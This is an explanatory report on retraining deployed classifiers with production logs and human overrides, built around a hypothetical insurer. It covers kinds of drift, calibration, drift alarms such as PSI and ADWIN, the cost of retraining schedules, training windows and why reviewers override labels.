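# Periodic retraining of deployed classifiers on production data and human overrides

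## What is retrained each quarter, and what is drift?

A classifier is a program that assigns each case it receives to one of a fixed set of labels, such as marking an insurance claim valid or invalid. Many organisations let a classifier decide the cases on which it is confident, send the rest to people, and retrain it every few months on the record of cases handled since the last training. Retraining is meant to keep the classifier up to date with changes in the business's products, customers and rules, which are usually called drift. But the classifier's own decisions make up much of the record used to train the next version.

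### The path of a case

When an insurer receives a claim for a stolen bicycle, its classifier uses inputs such as the amount, the age of the policy and the claimant's description of the theft to compute a score. The score is the estimated probability that a label, in this case "valid", is right. If the score is at or above a confidence threshold chosen by the insurer, the claim is handled without human review. UiPath, a vendor of automation software, advises a strict threshold for financial transactions, because a wrongly processed one can cost a great deal, and manual review for those that score below it.

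Exception rules are hand-written conditions that take precedence over the classifier's score for a defined kind of case. For example, a rule might send any claim on a policy less than thirty days old to a person, even if it scores 0.99. When no rule applies and the score reaches the threshold, the insurer's software pays the claim. Otherwise the claim goes to a reviewer, who usually sees the classifier's proposed label and either accepts it or overrides it by replacing it with another. Either way, the case log records the inputs, the score, the proposed label, who or what acted, the action taken and any later outcome, such as an appeal or a finding of fraud. At the end of the quarter, engineers select entries from the log as the training set for the next model.

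For example, a hypothetical insurer receives 100,000 claims a quarter, and its classifier estimates whether each one is valid. The insurer automatically pays the 80,000 claims that score at least 0.90. The other 20,000 go to reviewers, who see the proposed label and change it in 3,000 cases. (For simplicity, no exception rule diverts any claim.) *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes a more general arrangement with two thresholds. Cases below the lower threshold get an automatic "no", cases at or above the upper one get an automatic "yes", and humans review those in between. The hypothetical insurer never refuses a claim automatically, so its lower threshold is in effect zero.

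Commercial products work in much the same way. Salesforce's *Learn about Einstein case classification* describes software that fills in a field automatically when its confidence is highest, preselects a value for a member of staff to confirm when confidence is lower, and otherwise offers three suggestions. ServiceNow's *Create and train a classification solution*, the manual for a tool that categorises and routes support tickets, gives an example training set of resolved or closed tickets from the last twelve months. Customers can schedule the tool to regenerate the model at intervals of up to 180 days.

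Not every workflow takes the last step, from log to training set. In the one that UiPath's *Human-in-the-loop validation* describes, a reviewer's correction lets the case proceed but never reaches the model. Instead, the software tags the message as an exception, and a separate model trainer labels it later. UiPath says this protects the training data from incomplete or biased annotations.

Much of the writing on this subject describes learning from "agent actions", but "agent" can mean a person or a program. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the agents are customer-support staff at Airbnb, who judge a language model's suggested replies while serving customers. In *Trace2Policy* (2026), the agent is software that proposes a decision on each waybill, the document that accompanies a shipment, and human auditors check it. A log entry reading "agent approved" would be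 a person's judgement in the first system and a program's output in the second.

"Retraining" is also used loosely. For a small model, it means fitting all the parameters again on fresh records. For a language model, it more often means fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on the organisation's own cases. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) describes developers fine-tuning an open model of eight billion parameters on a company's historical warranty claims and running it on local machines to keep the claim data inside the company. An organisation can also leave the parameters alone and change what the model looks up. *Class-RAG* (2024) describes a content-moderation system with a library of labelled examples. For each new prompt, it retrieves the two nearest safe and the two nearest unsafe examples, and a language model uses them to classify the prompt.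 *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) notes that refreshing the stored documents updates such a system at once. In *Trace2Policy*, an update edits rules. Once five or more similar errors accumulate, a revision round typically changes one or two rules and tests them on past cases. The production system it reports on was 1,193 lines of Python, with a language model as a fallback that handled none of the cases.

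A wrong label in the log can do harm whether it ends up in a model's parameters, its library or a rule.

### Three kinds of drift

Write X for the inputs and Y for the true label. The joint probability P(X, Y), how often each combination of inputs and label occurs, splits into factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y).

Both *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) classify drift by which of these factors changes.

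In covariate drift, the input distribution P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. After a hailstorm, claims for damaged roofs rise from 2% to 15% of incoming claims. A roof claim with given photographs and a given weather record is still as likely to be valid as before. The patterns the classifier learned still hold, but its training data included few roof claims, so its scores for them may be poor.

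In label shift, the frequency of each label, P(Y), changes, but the distribution of inputs within each label, P(X | Y), stays the same. Suppose more policyholders invent losses during a recession, in the same ways as before. Invalid claims rise from 5% to 10% of the total, but they still look like past invalid claims, and valid claims still look like past valid ones.

In concept drift, the correct label for the same input changes, so P(Y | X) changes. On 1 July the insurer rewrites its policies to exclude bicycles left outdoors overnight, so a claim that was valid in June would be invalid in July even if it were worded identically. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* calls this perhaps the hardest kind of drift to adapt to, because P(Y | X) is what a classifier tries to estimate.

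The types of drift overlap more than their definitions suggest. Label shift also changes the probability that a given claim is valid. A claim with a correct score of 0.90 has odds of 9 to 1 of being valid. In the recession, the overall odds fall from 19 to 1 (95% valid) to 9 to 1 (90% valid). By Bayes' rule, the odds for every claim shrink by the same factor, 9/19, so the claim that scored 0.90 now has odds of 81 to 19, a probability of 0.81. The insurer still pays it automatically, and claims at the threshold are invalid nearly twice as often as before.

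*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) defines concept drift as any change in P(Y | X), so the recession would count too. The stricter definition also requires the distribution of inputs to stay the same. For the insurer, the useful difference is in how the scores can be corrected. The recession did not change what makes a claim valid, and multiplying the odds of every claim by one correction factor corrects all the scores. No single factor can correct them after the new bicycle clause, because the clause affects bicycle claims but not burst-pipe claims.

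Some kinds of drift can also be detected sooner than others. A statistical test that compares this quarter's inputs with last year's needs no labels. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) uses a variant in which a second classifier is trained to distinguish training data from live data. The more accurate it is, the more the two differ. In the paper's example, the alarm began in late March 2020, just as the main model's accuracy started to fall. But if the inputs look the same and only their correct labels have changed, comparing inputs can't reveal the drift, and detecting it requires trustworthy labels for recent cases.

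Regulators sometimes use "drift" to mean a loss of performance rather than the change in data that causes it. The NAIC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2023), a model bulletin from the association of US state insurance regulators, defines "model drift" as the decay of a model's performance arising from changes in the data. It lists drift among the assessments expected of insurers, and it covers claim payment. The two senses are not equivalent, since data can change without reducing a model's performance.

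### Data corruption

Some changes in the data are errors that a model should not be trained on. Suppose a software release starts to send claim amounts in pence instead of pounds, so that a £400 bicycle arrives as 40,000. A test on the inputs raises the same alarm as it would for real covariate drift. If the insurer responds by retraining, the candidate (the retrained model proposed to replace the one in service) learns to treat 40,000 as an ordinary price for a bicycle, and it goes wrong again when somebody fixes the bug. The remedy is to repair the feed and correct or discard the affected log entries before considering retraining.

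*Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* distinguishes slow shifts in the distribution, which retraining can fix, from silent pipeline errors, which need engineers' attention at once. It counts both corrupted data and stale data, which fail to change when they should, as errors. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023), a study at Meta, explains why such errors are hard to catch. A model there may take tens of thousands of input features, and bugs outside the model developers' control almost always corrupt some of them. Often this does no harm because the corrupted features hardly matter to the model. Nobody knows in advance how much corruption a given model will tolerate, so the study calls for automatic data checks before retraining, with an alert that lets engineers block a suspect model from release.

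It can be hard to tell a data fault from drift. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical prediction systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models. The decline in their performance was associated with missing inputs, late data and changes in which inputs were available, and hardly at all with patient demographics. These are only associations, and the systems were anonymised. A laboratory value that arrives too late for the prediction may be a fault, or the hospital may have permanently changed its routine. A model should adapt to a permanent change but not to a fault. Statistics alone cannot show which it is, so somebody has to find out why the value is late.

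### Calibration and discrimination

Drift can harm a classifier's calibration, its discrimination, or both. Calibration is how closely scores match observed frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, nine in ten of the cases it scores 0.9 are right. Discrimination is how well the scores rank cases. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen valid claim scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

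AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it. Calibration would be ruined, though, because claims scored 0.45 would turn out valid nine times in ten. In the recession example, too, calibration gets worse while AUROC stays the same. AUROC compares one valid claim with one invalid claim, so it does not depend on how many of each there are, and pure label shift does not change it. But only 81% of claims scored 0.90 are now valid. The insurer uses the absolute value of the score to decide which claims to pay automatically, and this problem would not appear in the AUROC on the monthly dashboard.

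Kopanitsa observed this pattern in practice. For a system that predicts sudden deterioration in hospital patients, AUROC fell from 0.82 at validation to 0.81 in the first six months of use, while the calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88. (A slope of 1 is ideal; a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated.) AUROC later fell to 0.78 and the slope to 0.71. An imaging-based system in the same study lost more of its ranking ability, with AUROC falling from 0.86 to 0.79, but its slope fell only to 0.89.

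A model's ranking can also get worse while its calibration barely changes. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) reports a risk model whose C-statistic, a close relative of AUROC, fell from 0.845 to 0.814 in men as the starting point for prediction moved later into follow-up. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was 0.001 in the first year and only 0.003 in the fourth. Ranking probably got worse because people at high risk had their medical events early and left the group. The people who remained were more alike, which made them harder to rank even with accurate probabilities.

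How much needs retraining depends partly on the kind of drift. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of a Silesian intensive-care registry, distinguishes "level drift", which can be corrected by re-estimating the baseline risk, from "structural drift", which calls for a new model. Of 37 adjusted associations between patient factors and death, 15 changed between the periods compared. A model built on these associations could still rank later patients by risk, apparently because the individual changes partly cancelled out. Its main fault was that the overall level of risk had shifted.

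Organisations that track only AUROC would miss such a fault, and this practice seems common. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review in which a measure of discrimination was reported for 63% of prediction models and a measure of calibration for 36%.

### Why train on the log, and what that assumes

The log is attractive as training material partly because it is recent. UiPath's *Maintaining a model in production* suggests drawing new training examples from the last three or six months, so that the model does not rely only on data from before the business changed. The log is also plentiful. ServiceNow recommends between 30,000 and 300,000 records, and the invented insurer collects 100,000 in a quarter. It costs almost nothing because the insurer already pays its reviewers to decide claims. *Trace2Policy*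 describes "zero marginal annotation cost" for the same reason. Most importantly, the log contains corrections, which show where the present model went wrong on real cases.

Before the Airbnb pilot, Zhao and colleagues prepared training labels offline, from production logs and simulated data, and each model update took three months. During the pilot, 40 support staff labelled more than 5,000 cases as they worked, and updates took weeks. One task was to find help documents relevant to a customer's question. The original model placed 63.4% of the relevant documents among its top 75 results. Training on the offline labels raised this to 67.0%, and training on the live labels to 70.8%.

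About half of the improvement came from training on the company's own data at all, and the other half from the live labels. The contribution of the live labels may be overstated, because the test cases came from the same labelling exercise and may favour a model trained on labels of that kind. Zhao and colleagues also used a language model to filter out 14.3% of the examples as inconsistent or unreliable. Without the filter, the figure dropped back to 67.0%, no better than with the offline labels. Their staff also gave explicit judgements about the model's suggestions, which provide more information than a record of who approved what.

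Training on the log teaches the model to predict the recorded label for cases like those in the log, but the insurer wants the true label for next quarter's cases. The argument for using the log therefore assumes that it represents those cases and that its labels are right. Vendors state the second condition but leave customers to meet it. In its manual, ServiceNow asks for training records whose target fields "contain only correct values", and its *Creating and training solutions* adds that if closed tickets can still be revised for a month, the customer should leave out the newest ones.

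This requirement is hard for the invented insurer to meet. If the 80,000 automatic payments had an average score of 0.98, and the scores were perfectly calibrated, 1,600 of those claims would be invalid. The log records them as valid unless a later outcome reveals the error. In another 17,000 entries, a reviewer accepted the label after seeing the classifier propose it. In the remaining 3,000, the reviewer disagreed with the classifier but may have been wrong.

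## Does retraining every quarter correct drift?

Suppose for now that the labels in the insurer's case log are right, and that its classifier does not affect which claims it receives. Drift then comes only from outside, through storms, recessions, new products and new policy terms. Retraining can correct this drift only as far as the training data reflect it, and only once somebody has collected and labelled those data. The insurer must choose when to retrain and how far back its training data should go.

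A team can retrain a classifier on a fixed schedule or wait for an alarm. Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025) call these periodic and informed retraining in *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*. Commercial tools offer both. *Retraining*, the manual for DataRobot's platform for managing deployed models, lists schedules from daily to quarterly, as well as triggers that start a retrain when the model's measured accuracy falls or its inputs drift past a limit.

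A quarterly schedule is easy to plan around, but its dates don't depend on whether the data has changed. The insurer might retrain through four quarters in which the data stays stable, then wait eleven weeks for the next date after the data changes. Retraining when a drift alarm goes off should avoid both problems, but whether it does depends on what the alarm measures and how soon it goes off.

### Alarms on the inputs

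Banks have long used an alarm called the population stability index (PSI) to check whether today's loan applicants still resemble the people on whose records they built a credit-scoring model. An analyst divides an input, or the score itself, into bins. Let q_j be the share of cases in bin j when the bank built the model, and p_j the share now. Then

PSI = Σ_j (p_j − q_j) ln(p_j / q_j).

A bin adds zero to the population stability index if its share has not changed, and a positive amount if its share has moved in either direction, because the difference between the two shares and the logarithm of their ratio have the same sign. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index and its usual thresholds to work by Lewis in 1994. The bank does nothing if the index is below 0.10, investigates if it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and may need to rebuild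 the model if it is above 0.25.

The hailstorm raised roof claims from 2% to 15% of the insurer's total. With two bins, roof claims and all others, the roof bin adds 0.13 × ln(7.5) = 0.262 and the other bin adds −0.13 × ln(0.85/0.98) = 0.019. The total, 0.28, is above the upper threshold.

Banks value the index because, like other comparisons of inputs, it needs no labels. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that takes on 100 customers and expects five to default within a year. The bank must wait until the year is over to check that forecast, but it can compare the new customers with earlier ones immediately.

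For the same reason, the index would miss the insurer's new bicycle clause, which would leave the PSI at zero.

It can also sound when nothing is wrong. In one example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a credit model treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. A new lender enters the market and checks everybody's credit for a marketing campaign. Every applicant now has one more enquiry on file and looks riskier, though nobody's risk has changed. The index cannot distinguish this from a real change in the applicants, and it does not measure how much any change affects the model's predictions. (The classifier's own decisions can also change who applies, which looks like outside drift.)

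The thresholds are another weakness, because they stay the same whatever the number of cases. Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 cases in ten equal bins, with no change in the population, and the PSI still reached 0.25 or more in 24% of them by chance. They then simulated samples of 500 cases from a population with a true shift of 0.1, and the PSI reached 0.25 in only 0.03% of them. That low rate is expected, because an accurate estimate of the shift would fall below 0.25. The main problem is that nobody has linked 0.25 to an amount of change that would harm a particular model.

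Ordinary significance tests have a different fault, which is that they flag trivial changes when there is enough data. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among a bank's 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard comparison of two distributions, gives a p-value of 0.15%, so the bank would conclude that its population had changed. The population stability index (PSI) for the same change is about 0.0001. Potgieter and colleagues propose a test that starts from a tolerance chosen by the business, such as five percentage points in any category, and adjusts its threshold to the number of cases. With that tolerance, an insurer with 100,000 claims a quarter would not get an alarm for every half-point change.

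The formula also fails when a bin is empty in one of the two periods, because the logarithm becomes infinite. An insurer that starts to cover electric scooters would have this problem as soon as it received its first scooter claim.

### Alarms on errors

A change in the correct labels shows up in the classifier's errors. The simplest error alarm goes off when the error rate over the last few hundred labelled cases passes a fixed limit. The Drift Detection Method instead compares the current error rate with the model's lowest so far. By default, the version in the Python library scikit-multiflow waits for at least 30 cases, then gives a warning at two standard deviations above the lowest error rate and declares drift at three (documentation for *skmultiflow.drift_detection.DDM*).

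*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, a method that removes the need to guess the period over which to average errors. ADWIN keeps a window of recent errors and tries dividing it at different points into an older and a newer part. The window grows as long as the two parts have similar error rates at every division. When the rates differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, ADWIN drops the older part and signals a change. Bifet and Gavaldà proved limits on its rates of false alarms and missed changes.

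ADWIN's protection against false alarms makes it slow to detect drift when there are few cases. It uses a Hoeffding bound, a limit on how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average, to set how much two batches' error rates must differ before it signals drift. Suppose the insurer accepts a 0.2% chance of a false alarm when it compares two batches of 250 claims. Under the basic form of the bound, the error rates must differ by about 17 percentage points. With two batches of 10,000 claims, a difference of 2.6 points is enough.

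All these error alarms depend on getting true labels quickly. If the insurer takes six months to investigate a suspected fraud, today's error rate describes claims from six months ago, and a fault that began in July might first show in January. The insurer may never learn whether most of the 80,000 claims it pays automatically were fraudulent. DataRobot therefore recommends accuracy triggers for uses where outcomes arrive quickly. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues had the same problem with models that predict failures in data centres. Engineers often have to trace the cause of a failure before anybody can label it, so the team tested drift detectors that use only the inputs.

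Overrides arrive much sooner than fraud findings, so a rise in the override rate could be an early warning of drift. But overrides cover only the claims that reviewers see, and the rate can rise for other reasons.

Some changes are known in advance and don't need a detector. The insurer wrote the bicycle clause and knows that it takes effect on 1 July, so it can use an exception rule to send all bicycle claims to reviewers from that date until it has enough new labels to retrain the classifier. If it waited for an alarm instead, it would make more wrong payments.

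### How often is retraining worth its cost?

The best interval between retrains depends on how fast errors build up and what a retrain costs. The following simplified calculation is this report's illustration, not a published result.

Suppose each retrain removes all the error that drift has caused, after which the excess error rate grows by g a quarter. The insurer handles N cases a quarter automatically, each error costs c, and each retrain costs R. If it retrains every T quarters, the excess error rises from zero to gT and averages gT/2. The cost per quarter is then

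NcgT/2 + R/T.

The first term is the cost of the extra errors, which rises as the interval gets longer. The second is the cost of retraining, which falls. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

T = √(2R / (Ncg)).

If N = 80,000, c = $100, R = $20,000 and the error rate grows by half a percentage point a quarter (g = 0.005), then Ncg = $40,000 and the best interval is one quarter. If drift is four times as fast (g = 0.02), the best interval is half a quarter, or about six weeks.

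The retraining interval does not have to be exact. In the slow-drift case, quarterly retraining costs $40,000 a quarter, half for errors and half for retraining. Retraining twice as often or half as often costs $50,000 a quarter, which is 25% more. An insurer with only a rough estimate of g can therefore still pick a reasonable schedule.

The assumption that a retrain removes all the excess error matters much more. Suppose reliable labels arrive one quarter late. The insurer's newest training data are then a quarter old, and the new model starts with an excess error of g instead of zero. With g = 0.005, this adds $40,000 a quarter, which doubles the total cost. The best interval stays the same, and only faster labels would recover the money, not extra retraining. Wrong labels would be worse, because retraining on them could add errors.

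The formula also assumes that drift is steady and that the insurer knows its speed. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) treats the harder case in which future performance is uncertain. At each period, the organisation can keep its model or train a new one, and it aims to minimise the total cost of errors and retraining over some horizon. The best choice depends on the errors of models it has not yet trained.

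The method forecasts those errors from the performance of past models. An organisation that has trained a model in each of the last several periods can test each one on data from every later period and tabulate how quickly its error grew. A simple regression on this table predicts the error of any model in any future period, with a margin of uncertainty. The method then compares the 95th percentile of total cost if the organisation retrains now with the 95th percentile if it waits, and picks the option with the lower figure. Using a high percentile instead of the average guards against underestimating the cost.

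Regol and colleagues measure the cost of a retrain as a fraction of the cost of getting every case in a period wrong. For the insurer, one retrain costs as much as 200 errors among 80,000 cases, a ratio of 0.0025. They report results on electricity price data at ratios of 0.1 and 0.9. At 0.1, the best schedule in hindsight retrained 5.6 times on average and had an accuracy of 83%. Their method retrained 2.5 times and reached 75%. ADWIN, at its stricter setting, retrained once and reached 70%. At 0.9, the best schedule never retrained and their method hardly ever did, but ADWIN still retrained once on average because drift detectors don't take cost into account.

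Across seven datasets, the method had the lowest combined cost on six and came a close second on the seventh, the flight-delay dataset. When retraining was cheap, it still retrained less than half as often as would have been best in hindsight. The insurer's retrains are much cheaper than any in that comparison. A retrain pays for itself if it lowers the insurer's error rate by more than 0.25 percentage points for one quarter. So the insurer has little to gain from avoiding an occasional unnecessary retrain, provided that $20,000 covers the real cost. Regol and colleagues count staff time, data cleaning and the risk of deploying a new model as well as computing. The total should also include the checks before release and the means to return to the incumbent if the candidate fails.

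### Six years at one hospital

In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the damage from drift retraining can repair. They used all 589,310 emergency presentations at a hospital near Perth, Western Australia, from 2016 to 2023. Their model uses information recorded at triage, such as age, urgency and main complaint, to predict whether a patient will be admitted. They trained it on data from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on each quarter from 2018 to 2023.

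The study compared a model that never changed after 2017 with two versions retrained on all the data so far, one every quarter and the other every half-year. Each version was tested only on patients who came after its training data. The bed error in the table compares predicted and actual daily admissions, averaged over each quarter. The expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

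| Average over 2018–23 | Never retrained | Retrained half-yearly | Retrained quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Daily bed error | 7.42 | 4.02 | 4.48 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.028 |

(The paper's abstract swaps the bed errors of the two retrained models. Its results table and text agree on the values given here.)

Retraining clearly helped, more with calibration than with ranking. AUROC rose by less than 0.02, while the calibration error and the bed error both fell by around 40% or more. The hospital admitted about 60 patients a day, so an error of seven beds would matter to the staff who have to find them.

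Retraining did not remove all the excess error, though the interval calculation assumes it does. The bed error was 0.04 on the training data and rose over the six years even for the retrained models, while their AUROC improved. Williams and colleagues suggest one reason is that every retrain used all the earlier data, so records reflecting a recent change in who came to the hospital, or whom it admitted, made up only a small part of the training set. The newest quarter was about 12% of the data at the first retrain and about 3% at the last.

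Williams and colleagues found no detectable benefit from retraining quarterly rather than half-yearly. In the first and third quarters of each year, both retrained models had learned from the same data. In the second and fourth, the quarterly model had learned from one more quarter. The gap between the models did not differ detectably between those two sets of quarters on AUROC, bed error or calibration. For bed error, the estimated effect was −0.12 (95% interval −0.71 to 0.46), so either schedule could still have a modest advantage. The result fits the calculation above, in which halving or doubling the retraining interval made only a moderate difference, but it does not show that half-yearly retraining would be enough for a business whose rules change more often.

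Drift at the hospital was uneven, so retraining on a fixed schedule helped little in the early years and more later. The models performed similarly in 2018. The gap between them grew mainly after the third quarter of 2020, and performance fell furthest in early 2022, when Western Australia had its first large wave of Covid-19.

A trigger based on the population stability index (PSI) would not have shown when retraining was needed. The PSI for the patient's main complaint was above 0.25 in 23 of the 24 quarters, including at least three in 2018, when the old model was still doing as well as the new ones. An insurer that retrained whenever the PSI passed 0.25 would have retrained almost every quarter.

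Williams and colleagues ran the test entirely on past records. No doctor saw the model's predictions, so the predictions could not affect who got a bed, and the hospital soon knew whether it had admitted each patient. The test therefore measures how well retraining corrects outside drift when the labels are complete, prompt and independent of the model. The insurer has none of these advantages. The test also covered only one type of model at one hospital, during a pandemic.

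### Fixed schedules against triggers

The hospital study did not test any triggers for retraining. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared a fixed schedule with two triggers in 3,933 simulated runs. One trigger retrained the model when its recent error rate passed a limit, and the other when the drift detector ADWIN signalled a change. In each run, a simple linear classifier received cases one at a time. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times, and a new model took effect only after a delay for training and release.

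Dasari imposed three patterns of drift. In abrupt drift, the relation between inputs and labels switched once, halfway through the stream. In gradual drift, it moved from the old relation to the new over 1,000 cases. In recurring drift, it alternated between the two, as it might with the seasons. The table shows accuracy on artificial data after the drift began, for models that were not updated between retrains.

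| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error limit | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrained | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule clearly performed best under abrupt and gradual drift. Under recurring drift, both triggers did slightly better, probably because they retrained soon after each switch, while scheduled retraining coincided with a switch only by chance. The triggers' advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

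The error limit failed because it reacted to noise. Before the drift, the model's normal error rate was 23.8%, and the limit was 27%. In a window of 200 cases, chance alone can push the error rate over that limit. When new models came into service quickly, the trigger used an average of 11.7 retrains before the drift and none after it. It was allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrains, which average 11.7, so it had used all of them before the drift began.

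ADWIN failed in the opposite way, using only 30% of the available retrains under gradual drift. It triggers a retrain only when newer errors differ clearly from older ones, and a slow decline never produces a clear difference. While choosing data for the study, Dasari also tried a set of card transactions, 3.5% of which were fraudulent. With a label that rare, the errors were so erratic that ADWIN used up its retrains on false alarms in 51 of 54 configurations. Invalid claims are nearly as rare, at 5% of the insurer's total.

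The same transactions show that monitoring inputs is a limited way to detect declining performance. Between the earlier and later halves of the data, 190 of the 428 features shifted, but the model's performance did not consistently fall.

The fixed allowance of retrains probably explains much of the error limit's poor result. In Dasari's runs, a false alarm could use up the last retrain, whereas in most businesses it costs money but does not rule out a retrain next month. A slower release process helped this trigger because it could not start a new retrain while the last was still under way. It therefore had retrains left when the drift came, and its accuracy after abrupt drift rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, about as good as the schedule's. An organisation could get the same benefit by setting a minimum time between retrains.

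Delay also reduced the number of retrains. When training and release took 520 cases and the schedule called for a retrain every 500, the simulator skipped every other one, so 20 planned retrains became about 10. DataRobot's product likewise does not start a retraining policy again until its current run is complete. If the insurer needs fourteen weeks to train, check and release a model, its quarterly schedule will produce a new model only every six months.

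The choice of retraining policy hardly mattered when the model was also updated slightly after every case, because these updates had already adapted it to the change before any policy triggered a full retrain. With these updates, none of 54 comparisons between policies showed a practically important difference. On artificial data, the model that was never fully retrained scored 77.4%, and the one retrained on a schedule scored 77.1%.

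These results do not show that every organisation should update its classifier continuously. In these runs, the true label arrived immediately after each prediction, which rarely happens in insurance or lending. Dasari used only a linear model, and a large language model might respond differently to small updates. The study also used real data from only two sources, network traffic and consumer loans. It built three streams from each and added artificial drift to both. The schedule also led on average on the real data. On the loans, it scored 70.4%, against 69.2% for ADWIN and 66.7% for the error limit, but three streams are too few for a firm ranking.

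Other studies have found more benefit from triggered retraining. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues tested models that predict disk and job failures, using data from Backblaze, Google and Alibaba. Retraining only when a detector found a change used up to 40% less energy than retraining on a fixed schedule. They add that the detector must be reliable, and the saving depended heavily on which one they used. Energy is also a small part of the cost of retraining for an organisation that pays people to check every new model.

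In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, Valli V and Ji (2026) let a program learn when to retrain a model. The program tried both updating the model and waiting, and learned from the results when each was better. On a stream of 120,000 flights, it updated the model in 1.6% of the periods and reached an F1 score of 0.21, while a fixed schedule updated it in 9.9% and reached 0.17. (F1 combines the share of predicted flight delays that were real with the share of real delays that the model caught.) Providing the labels up to ten batches late made little difference.

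This is weak evidence because the underlying model was almost no better than guessing. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on delayed and on punctual flights, was 50.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. About 17.5% of the flights were late, so a model that predicted a delay for every flight would have an F1 of 0.30, higher than every policy in the comparison. When a model is this poor, a policy that rarely updates it can outperform the others for reasons that have little to do with drift.

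On this evidence, a quarterly schedule is a sensible default for a model that stays fixed between retrains. An alarm can trigger an extra retrain when something changes sharply, if a minimum interval stops it from firing on noise. Dasari lists this kind of combination as future work, so its advantage is still a guess.

### Recent data or all past data?

The result of a retrain also depends on how far back the training data go. With a sliding window, an organisation trains only on the latest period and discards older data. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a lending example with a three-year window, in which the model for 2015 learns from loans issued between 2012 and 2014. If an organisation keeps the full history, the training set grows at every retrain, as it did at the hospital near Perth.

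Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues found that retraining on a sliding window used up to 25% less energy than retraining on the full history. Earlier work they cite found that both approaches kept failure-prediction models accurate. These results may not hold for other uses, because the better approach depends on which kind of drift has occurred.

The insurer should keep its old data after the hailstorm, because they still show correctly what makes a roof claim valid. But the bicycle clause makes older bicycle claims harmful as training data. If the insurer retrained at the end of September on the last two years of claims, seven-eighths of the bicycle claims would date from before the clause, and many would be correctly labeled valid under terms that no longer apply. The classifier would learn mostly the old rule. Training on only the last quarter would solve this, but it would also discard seven-eighths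 of the burst-pipe claims for no benefit.

The insurer can avoid that choice by dropping only the old bicycle claims that the clause affects, or by relabeling them under the new terms. It can also give the classifier the policy version as an input, so that it can learn both rules. Each of these remedies requires somebody to know what changed and when, so the sliding window is more useful for gradual changes that nobody can date.

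Short training windows handle seasonal changes poorly. Pipes burst in winter, and a model trained only on claims from July to September will have had few burst-pipe claims to learn from. The three-month window that UiPath mentions would always leave out the season about to begin, while twelve months of data include each season once.

If an alarm triggers a retrain soon after a change, the window is harder to choose because almost all the available data still come from before the change. On 10 July, even a one-month window would hold twice as many bicycle claims under the old terms as under the new. It may be better to route the affected cases to reviewers and retrain a few weeks later.

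The insurer can choose the length of the training window by experiment. Williams and colleagues recommend testing different windows, and DataRobot suggests running retraining strategies side by side and comparing the results. The insurer could train one candidate model on the last year of data and another on the last three years, then test both on a later quarter that neither was trained on.

The comparison depends on the accuracy of the labels in that later quarter, and the newest labels are the most likely to change. A claim from last month may still turn out to be fraudulent, and a customer may still appeal a refusal. Investigators have already found many of the errors in claims from two years ago. A short training window therefore reflects current conditions more closely but relies more on decisions that nobody has had time to correct.

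## What does a human override tell the classifier?

Last quarter, the insurer's reviewers changed the classifier's proposed label on 3,000 claims and left it unchanged on the other 97,000. Reviewers override labels for several reasons, some unrelated to the classifier's accuracy, and they also let wrong labels pass. An engineer preparing the next training set therefore can't safely assume that all 3,000 overrides corrected mistakes or that the other 97,000 labels were correct.

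### Five reasons for an override

The right training label depends on why the reviewer stepped in.

| Reason | Example | Training label |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier erred | The form dates the theft before the policy began, but the classifier proposed "valid" | The reviewer's label |
| The reviewer knew something absent from the inputs | The reviewer phoned the shop and learned that the receipt was forged | The reviewer's label, with the new fact as an input if possible |
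| Policy changed | The bicycle stood outdoors overnight, which the terms exclude from 1 July | The reviewer's label, for claims under the new terms only |
| One-off exception | A manager paid an invalid late claim because the customer had been in hospital | The classifier's original label |
| The reviewer erred | The reviewer misread an exclusion and refused a valid claim | The classifier's original label |

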